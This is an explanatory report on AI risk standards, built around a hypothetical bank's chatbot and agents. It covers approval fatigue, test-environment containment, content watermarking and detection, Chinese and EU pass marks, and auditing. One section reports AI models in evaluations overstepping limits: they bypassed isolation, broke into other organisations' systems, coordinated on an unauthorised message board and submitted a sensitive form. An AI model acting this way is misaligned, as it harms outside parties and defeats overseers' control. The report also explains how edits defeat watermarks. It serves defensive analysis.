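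Confirmation is also less reliable when bad requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is bad and an employee approves 200 a day, the employee sees a bad one about once a week and may stop reading carefully. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where staff reviewed training tasks that automated monitors had flagged. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Asking for approval only when an action is expensive or irreversible keeps the number of requests low enough for employees to read each one carefully.

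### NIST's overlays and CAISI's work on agents

NIST already has a large catalogue of security controls for computer systems, SP 800-53. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and adapts them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page last updated in October 2026, proposes five overlays for AI:

- assistants built on generative models
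- predictive AI
- single agents
- systems of several agents
- security controls for developers

A concept paper came out in August 2025. The only later text the page lists is an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026, a step before a first public draft. The project's name changed in October from COSAiS to COSIS. There is therefore an outline of the guidance for the bank's fraud-scoring system, but only a title and a short description for its chatbot and any agent it buys.

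CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, has done more on measurement than on requirements. Three of its staff co-wrote the competition paper, and the centre received the full set of attacks for research. NIST has an initiative meant to help agents act securely for their users and work with one another. NIST's draft vocabulary of attacks also names countermeasures, though their inclusion doesn't show how well they work.

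### When the test itself does damage

In 2026, agents under test broke into real systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in an internal cybersecurity test got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In tests built by an outside partner, Anthropic found four incidents in which its models gained access to other organisations' systems. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access.

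All of these models were running with reduced safeguards, which is normal when the purpose is to measure how dangerous a model could be. The test environment then has to do the work that filters do in a released product. Several of its weaknesses had little to do with the model:

- **Isolation that nobody had checked.** Anthropic says it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation.
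- **Tasks with no known solution.** OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that the agents discussed with one another on an unauthorised message board. Anthropic now wants testers to confirm that a task can be solved.
- **Unclear boundaries.** None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope. Its new rules call for explicit limits, worded as instructions instead of as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.
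- **No live monitoring.** Testers mostly read transcripts afterwards, if at all. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 of them and missed one of the four incidents.

Anthropic later checked which of its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on one released model would have blocked all three, but a monitor that relied on the model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious one. These results probably overstate how well the safeguards work, because Anthropic ran the checks itself, on incidents it already knew about. METR is investigating the incidents independently. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, have also published a report on OpenAI's incidents.

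Better models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In a simulated version of one test, the model behind Anthropic's worst incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also reports less serious cases outside cybersecurity tests, on real websites, including one in which a model submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

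The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are the closest thing to a standard for test environments. They include isolation, a stated scope, monitoring, a way to stop an agent quickly, and red-teaming the controls before use. They are voluntary and leave much of the detail to the organisation. Under their definition, a "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. An injected command counts as an instruction, so a bank that logged only control incidents would miss a payment that an attacker caused with an injected command. It has to record such payments separately as security incidents.

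### What no standard yet specifies

China sets numerical requirements for refusals, but no international standard says how to measure a filter's catch rate (the share of harmful requests it flags) and false-alarm rate (the share of harmless requests it flags) so that a buyer can compare suppliers. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 harmless requests without a single flag. Estimating the catch rate to within two percentage points takes only about 460 harmful requests, but if one in 10,000 requests is harmful, finding that many in real traffic would mean reading 4.6 million requests. Testers therefore write their own harmful requests, and somebody needs to check whether filters catch these more easily than real ones.

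For agents, no standard specifies how many injection attempts to make, what the attacker may know, or how many times to repeat each task. No standard requires testers to report completed tasks and unwanted actions from the same runs, either. A useful experiment would add the controls to one agent, one at a time. With about 1,400 runs per version, a tester would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unwanted actions from 4% to 2%, or a fall in completed tasks from 93% to 90%. The bank could then see how much each control reduces unwanted actions and completed tasks.

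Human approval has no agreed test, though one would be simple to run. A bank, for example, could add harmless imitations of bad requests to the approval queue and count how many its staff approve. If staff reject all of 60 such requests, the true miss rate is probably below 5%. The test should run for weeks, because how attentive staff are on the first morning is a poor guide to how attentive they will be in the second month.

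Nobody has set containment levels for AI test environments either. Biological laboratories have safety levels that rise with the danger of what they handle. A similar scale for AI tests could tie the required isolation to a model's abilities and to the safeguards testers have switched off. It would also need a rule for who inspects the environment before the first run, since neither Anthropic nor its partner had noticed the open connection in Anthropic's four incidents.

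## Marking and detecting generated content

Filters and permissions work only while content is inside an application. Suppose a rumour spreads that the bank is short of money, and somebody posts a picture of a long queue outside one of its branches. To find out whether a model made the picture, the bank and the newspapers can look for a signed record attached to the file, look for a watermark in the picture, or run a detector that searches for typical traces of generated content. These methods are the main technical controls for the information integrity risk on NIST's list.

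NIST reviewed all three in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4, November 2024) and concluded that none was enough by itself. Marking was mostly voluntary then, but China and the European Union have since made it compulsory.

### Signed records

The main specification for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A program that follows it attaches a small block of data, called a manifest, to each picture it creates. The manifest records which tool made the picture and can list later edits. It also contains a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. The company behind the tool then signs the manifest with a private cryptographic key.

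Anyone with C2PA software can check the record. The software recomputes the hash and uses the company's public certificate to verify the signature. If both checks succeed, the picture hasn't changed since the company signed it. The picture can still be misleading, because a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a staged queue.

Signed records are easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without one, and many platforms strip the record when they compress an upload. Editing software that supports C2PA can sign a new manifest that refers to the old one, but other software usually drops the record or leaves one that no longer matches the picture. Plain text can't carry a record, although a PDF can. A missing record is therefore very weak evidence about whether a picture is genuine.

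### Watermarks in pictures and text

An image watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels. The pattern covers the whole image, so it can often survive a screenshot, a crop or moderate compression. OpenAI puts both a C2PA record and Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark in its images, because the record holds more information and the watermark is harder to lose. Google opened its SynthID detector to everyone in October 2026, as Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. The detector checks images, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao.

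A watermark in text has to be in the choice of words, because there are no pixels to adjust. *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, proposes one of the simplest methods. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the previous token to select a random share of the vocabulary as "green", then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, a typical increase might raise that token's chance from 50% to 73%. The same increase in green scores would lower the chance of a non-green token from 99% to only 97%, so the method barely marks text where only one next token makes sense.

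A detector that knows the selection rule can work out the favoured tokens at every position without running the model. A person who writes without the model will hit a favoured token about a share γ of the time. If a text has T tokens and g of them are favoured, the detector computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. Take a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25 and 80 favoured tokens. Chance alone would give 50, so z = 30/√37.5, or about 4.9. The usual normal approximation puts the probability of such a high score in human text at about one in two million. The exact binomial calculation gives about one in 450,000, which is less impressive but still strong evidence. (Both assume that each token is an independent draw. A text that repeats a phrase breaks this assumption, so a careful detector counts the phrase once.)

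Short texts give much weaker evidence. If a text has only 50 tokens and 40% of them are still favoured, z falls to 2.4, and about one human text in 70 would score at least that high by chance.

Editing also weakens the evidence, and each replaced token does damage twice. The new token is favoured only by chance, and the detector now uses the wrong list for the token after it. If an editor replaces tokens at random in the 200-token text, the expected results are:

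| Tokens replaced | Favoured tokens | z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 4.9 |
| 10% | 74.3 | 4.0 |
| 25% | 66.9 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 57.5 | 1.2 |

A watermark that bases each token choice on the previous four tokens is more fragile, because replacing one token can spoil five checks. Replacing a quarter of the tokens would leave 0.75^5, or 24%, of the signal. Translation replaces every token and normally erases the watermark.

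### What companies now use for text

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method changes how often the model uses each word in a given context. Newer methods try to avoid this by changing only the source of randomness in word choice. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random to the players, but someone who knows the digits can recognise the game afterwards. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's text watermark, in which a secret key and the preceding few words determine each choice among suitable words.

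OpenAI's method, textGrain, leaves word choice partly to ordinary chance. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号*, gives a simplified example from one of its inventors, in which a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average over all keys is still 50%. In some earlier methods, the key and context fully determined the word, which could give users the same reply whenever they repeated a request. That would worsen the uniformity researchers already find in language models' output. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes using several secret keys as another way to keep replies varied.

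According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind served some Gemini users replies watermarked with SynthID-Text and found no statistically significant difference in their ratings. For this watermark at least, the evidence so far is against critics who say that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse.

A positive result is easier to misread. Anthropic's detector can show that Claude probably helped produce a text, but it can't distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. If a customer writes a complaint in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, the English version carries a watermark because Claude chose every word. If Claude only corrects the spelling, it may make too few changes to detect. A bank that treated every watermarked complaint as fake would be wrong about the translated one.

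### Detectors that need no mark

Other detectors, which the EU calls forensic, look for traces that nobody added deliberately. Developers usually train them on large collections of human and generated content. The traces include words and sentence patterns that models use often in text, and unusual textures and noise in pictures. The main advantage of these detectors is that a buyer can run them without help from the company whose model made the content. But the traces change with each new model, whereas a watermark stays the same until its developer changes it.

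| | Signed record | Watermark | Forensic detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer adds | A signed note attached to the file | A pattern in the pixels, sound or words | Nothing |
| Who can check | Anyone with C2PA software | Whoever can use the right detector | Anyone with access to a detector |
| After a screenshot | Lost | Often survives in pictures; survives in text if the words are copied out exactly | Writing style remains; fine traces in pictures may fade |
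| After compression | Lost unless the software keeps or renews it | Usually survives if moderate | Accuracy often falls for pictures |
| After translation | Lost if the text leaves its original file | Lost, though the translating model may add its own | The translator's style may hide the original |
| After editing | Valid only if the editing tool signs a new record | Weakens with each change | May fail after heavy rewriting |

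### Catch rates and false accusations

As with filters, a detector's catch rate means little without its false-alarm rate, and a false alarm here means wrongly accusing someone. Suppose 100 of 10,000 student essays are machine-written. Detector X catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of human essays, so it would find 95 generated essays and 495 honest students would be accused. Detector Y catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.1%, so it would find 80 and about ten honest students would be accused. Detector X would look better if suppliers advertised only the catch rate, so testers should first set an acceptable false-accusation rate and then compare catch rates at that level.

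OpenAI does this for textGrain. At a target of 1%, its detector finds the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. The detection rate is substantially lower for mathematics because it allows less choice of words. In a separate test on 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25%, which a student could do in a few minutes, cut it to 17%.

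Mistral reports catching 91–95% at a false-accusation rate of 0.1%, which is ten times stricter than OpenAI's target. Mistral's watermark may be better, but the companies didn't test the same texts with the same edits, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The developers also produced these results themselves, and outsiders can do little to check them while access to the detectors is limited. OpenAI gives access only to approved researchers and expert organisations, and Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service.

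The independent evidence on forensic detectors is better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial text detectors and one open model, with limits set in advance on how often they could flag human writing as generated. Only Pangram, a commercial detector, could meet a limit of 0.5% without detecting much less generated text. This is a strong result for Pangram and evidence that text detectors differ in reliability.

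Results for pictures are less encouraging. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on fakes that people had encountered online in 2024. Open-source image detectors scored 45% lower than on older test sets on a standard measure of how well they separate fake from genuine pictures. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Both studies predate the current models, so a buyer should ask for newer results, at a stated false-accusation rate, before using any of these products.

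### The EU's rules

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that put generative systems on the market, to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

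These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking, and this grace period is now over (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, gives providers a way to comply. Pictures, audio, video and documents such as PDFs normally need both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters discussed this threshold with major providers. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, says that watermarking harms quality only in very short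 texts.

Most of the bank's chatbot replies are probably below the threshold and need no watermark under the code, but a long letter about a loan would need one. If the bank counts as the provider of its chatbot, it can use the model developer's built-in watermark, but it remains responsible for the result.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the authorities by other means that their marking is adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them.

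Signatories must offer a free detector and open it to the public if the public may see the content. They may restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts, because a wrong result could mislead people. Forensic detectors are optional, since the drafters judged them not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

The code is much less specific about performance. It lists the changes a mark should withstand, including screenshots, compression, synonyms, paraphrase and translation, but sets no minimum detection rate for any of them. Until recognised tests exist, companies can use their own. A regulator therefore has no published figure for judging whether OpenAI's 17% detection rate after moderate editing is acceptable.

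### China's mandatory labelling standard

China's GB 45438-2025 took effect on 1 September 2025, together with labelling rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China. It is separate from the country's safety requirements for generative services. It is also more concrete than the EU's code about what people see:

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Signed metadata and a watermark for most files, under the code | Metadata with fixed fields, such as the provider and a content number; watermarks are encouraged |
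| Visible label | Deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest | Content that could mislead the public, including chat replies and synthetic voices |
| Size of label | Clear and noticeable, with no fixed size | In pictures, lettering at least 5% as high as the shortest side; in videos, at least two seconds at the start |
| Online platforms | Encouraged to preserve metadata | Must check for metadata and label posts as generated, possibly generated or suspected |

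The Chinese standard handles short text more simply, because a line saying that AI wrote the reply works for replies of any length. It also requires platforms to act when a picture arrives without metadata. But it doesn't require a cryptographic signature, and anyone can crop out a visible label or delete the metadata. Users can also ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

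The EU's marks should be harder to remove, but most people will never see them. Ball (2026) objects in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a friend who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The objection is fair wherever the duty to disclose deepfakes doesn't apply. The two approaches would work well together if platforms read a robust hidden mark and turned it into a visible label.

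### Forgers with unmarked tools

A forger who wants to start a run on a bank can download an open model and switch off its watermark. No marking rule will stop this, so marking should not be the bank's main defence against a determined attacker.

Watermarking can still catch a large share of ordinary fakes, because many people use whatever tool is most convenient. Suppose half of the pictures in some category are fake, 80% of the fakes come from tools that add watermarks, and detectors find 90% of those watermarks. Checking for watermarks then catches 72% of the fakes. Among the pictures without a detected watermark, the share of fakes drops from 50% to about 22%.

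Now suppose the fakes come from organised fraudsters, only 10% of whom use marked tools. The share of fakes among unmarked pictures is still about 48%, so the absence of a mark is almost no evidence that a picture is genuine. People who get used to seeing labels may nevertheless trust everything without one. A detector should report "no known mark found" and never "genuine".

The bank can also sign its own content. If its announcements and official photographs always carry signed records, journalists can verify a real statement from the bank even when they can't prove that another one is fake. A forger using a model that doesn't mark its output still can't produce the bank's signature without stealing its key.

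### Common tests and detection across companies

C2PA provides a shared format for signed records, but there is no equivalent for watermarks. On the day the grace period ended, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reported that the EU's common marking standard and its detailed rules for detection across systems were still being written.

A shared robustness test would be fairly easy to build. Each company could supply 1,000 marked passages at each of several lengths. A laboratory would apply the same synonym swaps, cuts, paraphrases and translations to all of them, then report the catch rate at a false-accusation rate of 0.1%. With 1,000 passages, it could estimate each catch rate to within about three percentage points. Showing that the false-accusation rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 human texts with no false alarms, by the 3/n rule. The laboratory should report the false-accusation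 rate separately for people writing in a second language, since a low average could hide many false accusations against them.

The test should also include forgery. Someone who can copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph can make real evidence look fake. The EU's code requires companies to assess this kind of attack but lets them choose which attacks to try.

Checking a text with more companies' detectors raises the chance of a false accusation. Suppose a newspaper runs a human-written article through 20 companies' detectors, each of which wrongly flags 1% of human-written text. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one detector flags the article is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each detector's rate would have to be about 0.05%, and each would then miss more of the text generated by its own company's models.

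Under the code, signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can agree on a common way to send queries, build a shared detector or add a public signpost, which is a mark that identifies which detector to use. A signpost would avoid most of the unnecessary checks, but only if it survives the same edits as the watermark. The code lets companies choose different solutions, so the newspaper could still need several tools. A joint trial with mixed, unlabelled content from many companies would show whether one query is enough to find the right mark and how often the combined system wrongly identifies human work as generated.

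## Pass marks and release decisions

By now the bank has a benchmark grade for its chatbot, a list of flaws from its red team, and measured rates of unsupported claims and blocked customers. Someone has to decide whether to release the chatbot, restrict it or hold it back, and later whether to withdraw it. China has a standard with numerical pass marks. The European Union lets the developers of the most capable models set their own limits but regulates how they set them. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their general guidance on checking models with a text that excludes generative AI.

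### China's numbers

The main Chinese text is GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. The "T" marks a recommended standard, unlike China's mandatory labelling standard, but it still carries weight because it supports the official filing of services that can shape public opinion. Under TC260-003, providers were to assess themselves or hire a third party, and submit the report when they filed.

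The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. For each risk, the provider has to write a minimum number of test questions:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
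| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breaches of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in services with higher safety needs, such as medical or financial information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers; answers that don't help the user | 20 |

The full set must have at least 2,000 questions. The provider also writes at least 500 questions that the service should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and updates all the sets at least once a month. The questions it should answer have to cover subjects such as China's political system, beliefs and history, so a general service can't pass by refusing everything political.

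Suppose the bank opens a text chatbot to the public in China and follows the standard. Assessors draw random samples from each set, with these results:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | The chatbot's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% | 934 of 1,000 (93.4%) |
| Acceptable replies, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90% | 941 of 1,000 (94.1%) |
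| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% | 287 of 300 (95.7%) |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% | 14 of 300 (4.7%) |

The chatbot passes every test, but only the 90% mark is a requirement in the main text. The two refusal marks are in an appendix of reference methods. The main text requires only that a service refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal or harmful content, and answer all others. In TC260-003, the refusal marks were requirements.

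The 2025 standard has criteria for judging each item separately but no rule for an overall verdict. Under TC260-003, a provider that failed some provisions got an overall verdict of "partially met" and had to explain the failures. Both documents give the authorities a reference for their own judgement, and neither requires a service that fails to stay off the market.

### What the chatbot's pass does not show

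The chatbot correctly refused 287 of the 300 questions, only two more than it needed, and chance alone can produce a result like that. A chatbot with a true rate of 94%, below the pass mark, has about a 28% chance of passing on a random set of 300 questions. The standard doesn't limit the number of attempts, and with five fresh sets the chance of passing at least once rises to about 80%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95%, the bank would need 292 correct refusals.

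The average can also hide complete failure on some risks. If the full set has exactly 2,000 questions, 14 of the risks may have only 20 each. A service could give an unacceptable reply to every question on nine of them, including privacy and defamation, and still score about 91% if it answered everything else acceptably. Gross inaccuracy, the risk that matters most for a bank's customers, may have only 20 questions, so a chatbot that got them all wrong would lose one percentage point.

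Scores also can't be compared between services, because each provider writes its own questions. This especially affects the 5% limit on wrongful refusals, because refusal rates vary so much between test sets that a provider can meet the limit by choosing easy questions. The standard also suggests using a set of risk questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it doesn't require the final test to use different questions.

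The 90% mark applies to what the model writes before any other processing. If the bank has good output filters, customers may see fewer bad replies than the score suggests. This makes the mark less lenient than it looks, but a pass gives no information about the filters.

The 31 risks don't explicitly include weapons, cyberattacks or the actions of agents. TC260-003 had a paragraph telling providers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help create biological or chemical weapons, but the 2025 standard omits it. The 2025 standard also gives no reason for setting the mark at 90%. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, so some of the companies that have to pass the test also helped set the mark.

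*Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how much Chinese companies are following the standard while they rush to develop new models.

### Limits that the developer sets

In July 2025, the EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers release decisions. It applies to developers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The bank isn't one of these developers. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

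These developers must always assess four risks: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier above the level the model has reached. The developer explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, evaluates the model and applies a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

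Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into simulated company networks by itself. The developer has decided beforehand that a success rate above 20% calls for stronger safeguards. The model succeeds in 28 of 200 tasks, or 14%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The developer adds those five points, and five more because attackers might get more out of the model than the testers did. The total is 24%, which is above the threshold, so the developer can't release the model to everyone with its current safeguards. It might add filters, limit access to vetted customers and assess the risk again.

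A rival with the same results might have set its limit at 40% and released its model at once. Both companies could be following the Code, because it doesn't prescribe a limit or a formula for the margin. The rival would have to write its own justification for its limit.

The Code is stricter about the evaluations. Their results must be reproducible, accurate for the test setting (internal validity) and a reasonable guide to what the model does outside it (external validity). Large enough samples, repeated runs and keeping test questions out of the training data help to show internal validity. To show external validity, the developer in the example could document how its simulated networks differ from real, defended ones.

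The Code also gives 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than a suitable reference model or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. These rules would make the two rivals' 14% figures comparable in quality, even though the rivals have different limits.

CSET considers the requirement to define the criteria in advance an important safeguard, because it prevents developers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This is right in principle, but the timing is loose. A developer can finalize its framework, which contains the criteria, as late as two weeks before the model goes on the market, when it probably has early test results. It can also update the framework later if it records how and why.

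The developer must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the decision and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. These conditions are useful because they give everyone an agreed reason to reopen the decision. The developer in the example might write that it will reassess the model if outsiders find a reliable way past its filters. The Code doesn't require the AI Office to approve the report before release, and in some cases the developer can send the full version up to 15 business days late.

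Who makes the decision matters as much as the criteria. The Code avoids the conflict of interest in the Japanese red-teaming guide by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who has no responsibility for research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist for dividing oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. A bank could adopt this arrangement without the rest of the Code.

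### What the EU can enforce now

Whether or not they sign the Code, developers of systemic-risk models are required by the AI Act to evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have two more years to comply for models that were already on the market.

The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler says the office now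 expects developers either to have signed the Code or to comply in another way.

The Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so a regulator who objects to the rival's 40% limit would have to show that the reasoning behind it is poor. That takes experts and access to the model. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from civil-society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament, who object that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about evaluation results and computing power. Without that capacity,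 the Commission can catch a developer that skipped its assessment much more easily than one whose assessment was lenient.

The bank's own decision falls under other parts of the Act. Since August, it has had to tell customers in the EU that they are talking to a machine. The rules for certain high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Those rules will matter if the bank uses AI to judge whether people can borrow.

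### US banks after April 2026

In 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the three regulators replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13.

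The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators won't criticise a bank for departing from it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

There was a real problem with applying the old approach to chatbots. The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A chatbot's reply usually isn't an estimate of anything, so some of the usual checks fit it badly:

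| Check | Model that predicts loan defaults | Chatbot built on a bought-in model |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Examine the theory, the data and the choice of variables | The bank can't see most of the training data, and no theory predicts a particular reply |
| Outcomes analysis | Compare predicted defaults, say 3%, with actual ones a year later, say 3.4% | There is no later outcome to compare with most replies, so somebody has to judge them |
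| Monitoring | Watch for changes in borrowers or in the error rate | Reading logs works, but the supplier may change the model |
| Checks on suppliers | Review the supplier's documents and test the model on the bank's loans | The bank can test the whole application but may see little of the model |

The poor fit justifies rewriting these checks for generative AI, but it's a weak reason for leaving the technology out of the guidance altogether. Independent review, clear responsibility and regular monitoring suit a chatbot at least as well as a credit model. The exclusion also has the odd effect that the guidance covers the bank's conventional fraud-scoring system but not its chatbot, whose errors are harder to predict.

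The bank must still comply with fair-lending law, the bans on unfair and deceptive practices, and the rules on protecting customers' data, whether an employee or a chatbot answers the customer. Under the OCC's framework, examiners can also ask why the bank released the chatbot, even though no model-risk guidance defines what would count as a good reason.

In April the regulators said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. The request would only gather opinions, so a bank that wants a release rule for its chatbot has to write its own.

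### Auditors before standards

In January 2025, NIST published the second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), its voluntary guidance for developers. It recommends that developers consider how much a model adds to what people could already do, and manage the risk of misuse before release. Like the EU's Code, it lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

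Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with the president in September.

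On this schedule, the companies hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Until the standards are in place, an auditor can check whether a company followed its own policy, but has no common basis for saying the policy is too weak.

Auditing a release decision is different from testing a model. An outside evaluator might confirm that the developer's model breaks into 14% of the simulated networks. An auditor would ask whether that result led to the right decision under the developer's own rules, and would need to see:

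- dated copies of the criteria, to confirm that the developer set them before the results came in
- every test run, including those the developer left out of its report
- proof that the released version, with its filters and settings, is the one that the testers examined
- the names of the people who approved the release, and any objections from staff
- a sample of the tests, to run again independently

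The list of test runs is probably the most important item. Without it, a developer could run a test six times, report only the best result, and pass an audit with accurate paperwork. The auditor also needs some independence from the client, because developers have so much influence over outside assessments. The EU's Code requires independent evaluators to have no financial dependence on the developer. If the American standards contain no similar rule, a company can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

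### Fixed numbers or judgement

A company can't quietly lower a fixed pass mark when a competitor is about to release something better. A fixed mark can also make products comparable, so that a buyer knows what a pass means, but only if everyone takes the same test. China fixes the mark but lets each provider write the questions, which removes most of the comparability and still leaves providers an incentive to prepare for the test. Blind tests on shared hidden data, which NIST has begun for other kinds of AI, would make a fixed mark much more useful.

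Case-by-case judgement can allow for how bad the failures are. The bank might release the chatbot with a better filter if its 66 unacceptable replies were mildly insulting, but not if even three of them revealed another customer's balance. Judgement can also cover risks that nobody had listed when the standard came out. But the person judging usually works for the company that wants to sell the product, and can nearly always find a reason to call a disappointing result acceptable.

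The choice between a fixed pass mark and judgment probably depends on how often a failure occurs and how much harm it does. Fixed marks suit frequent, countable failures, such as wrong fees and wrongful refusals, because a test of reasonable size can measure them. No practical test can do this for rare, very serious failures. By the 3/n shortcut, showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses takes about three million clean trials. For those risks, somebody has to weigh several kinds of evidence instead, and the best protections are limits written down beforehand, a decision-maker who doesn't run the product, and an auditor.

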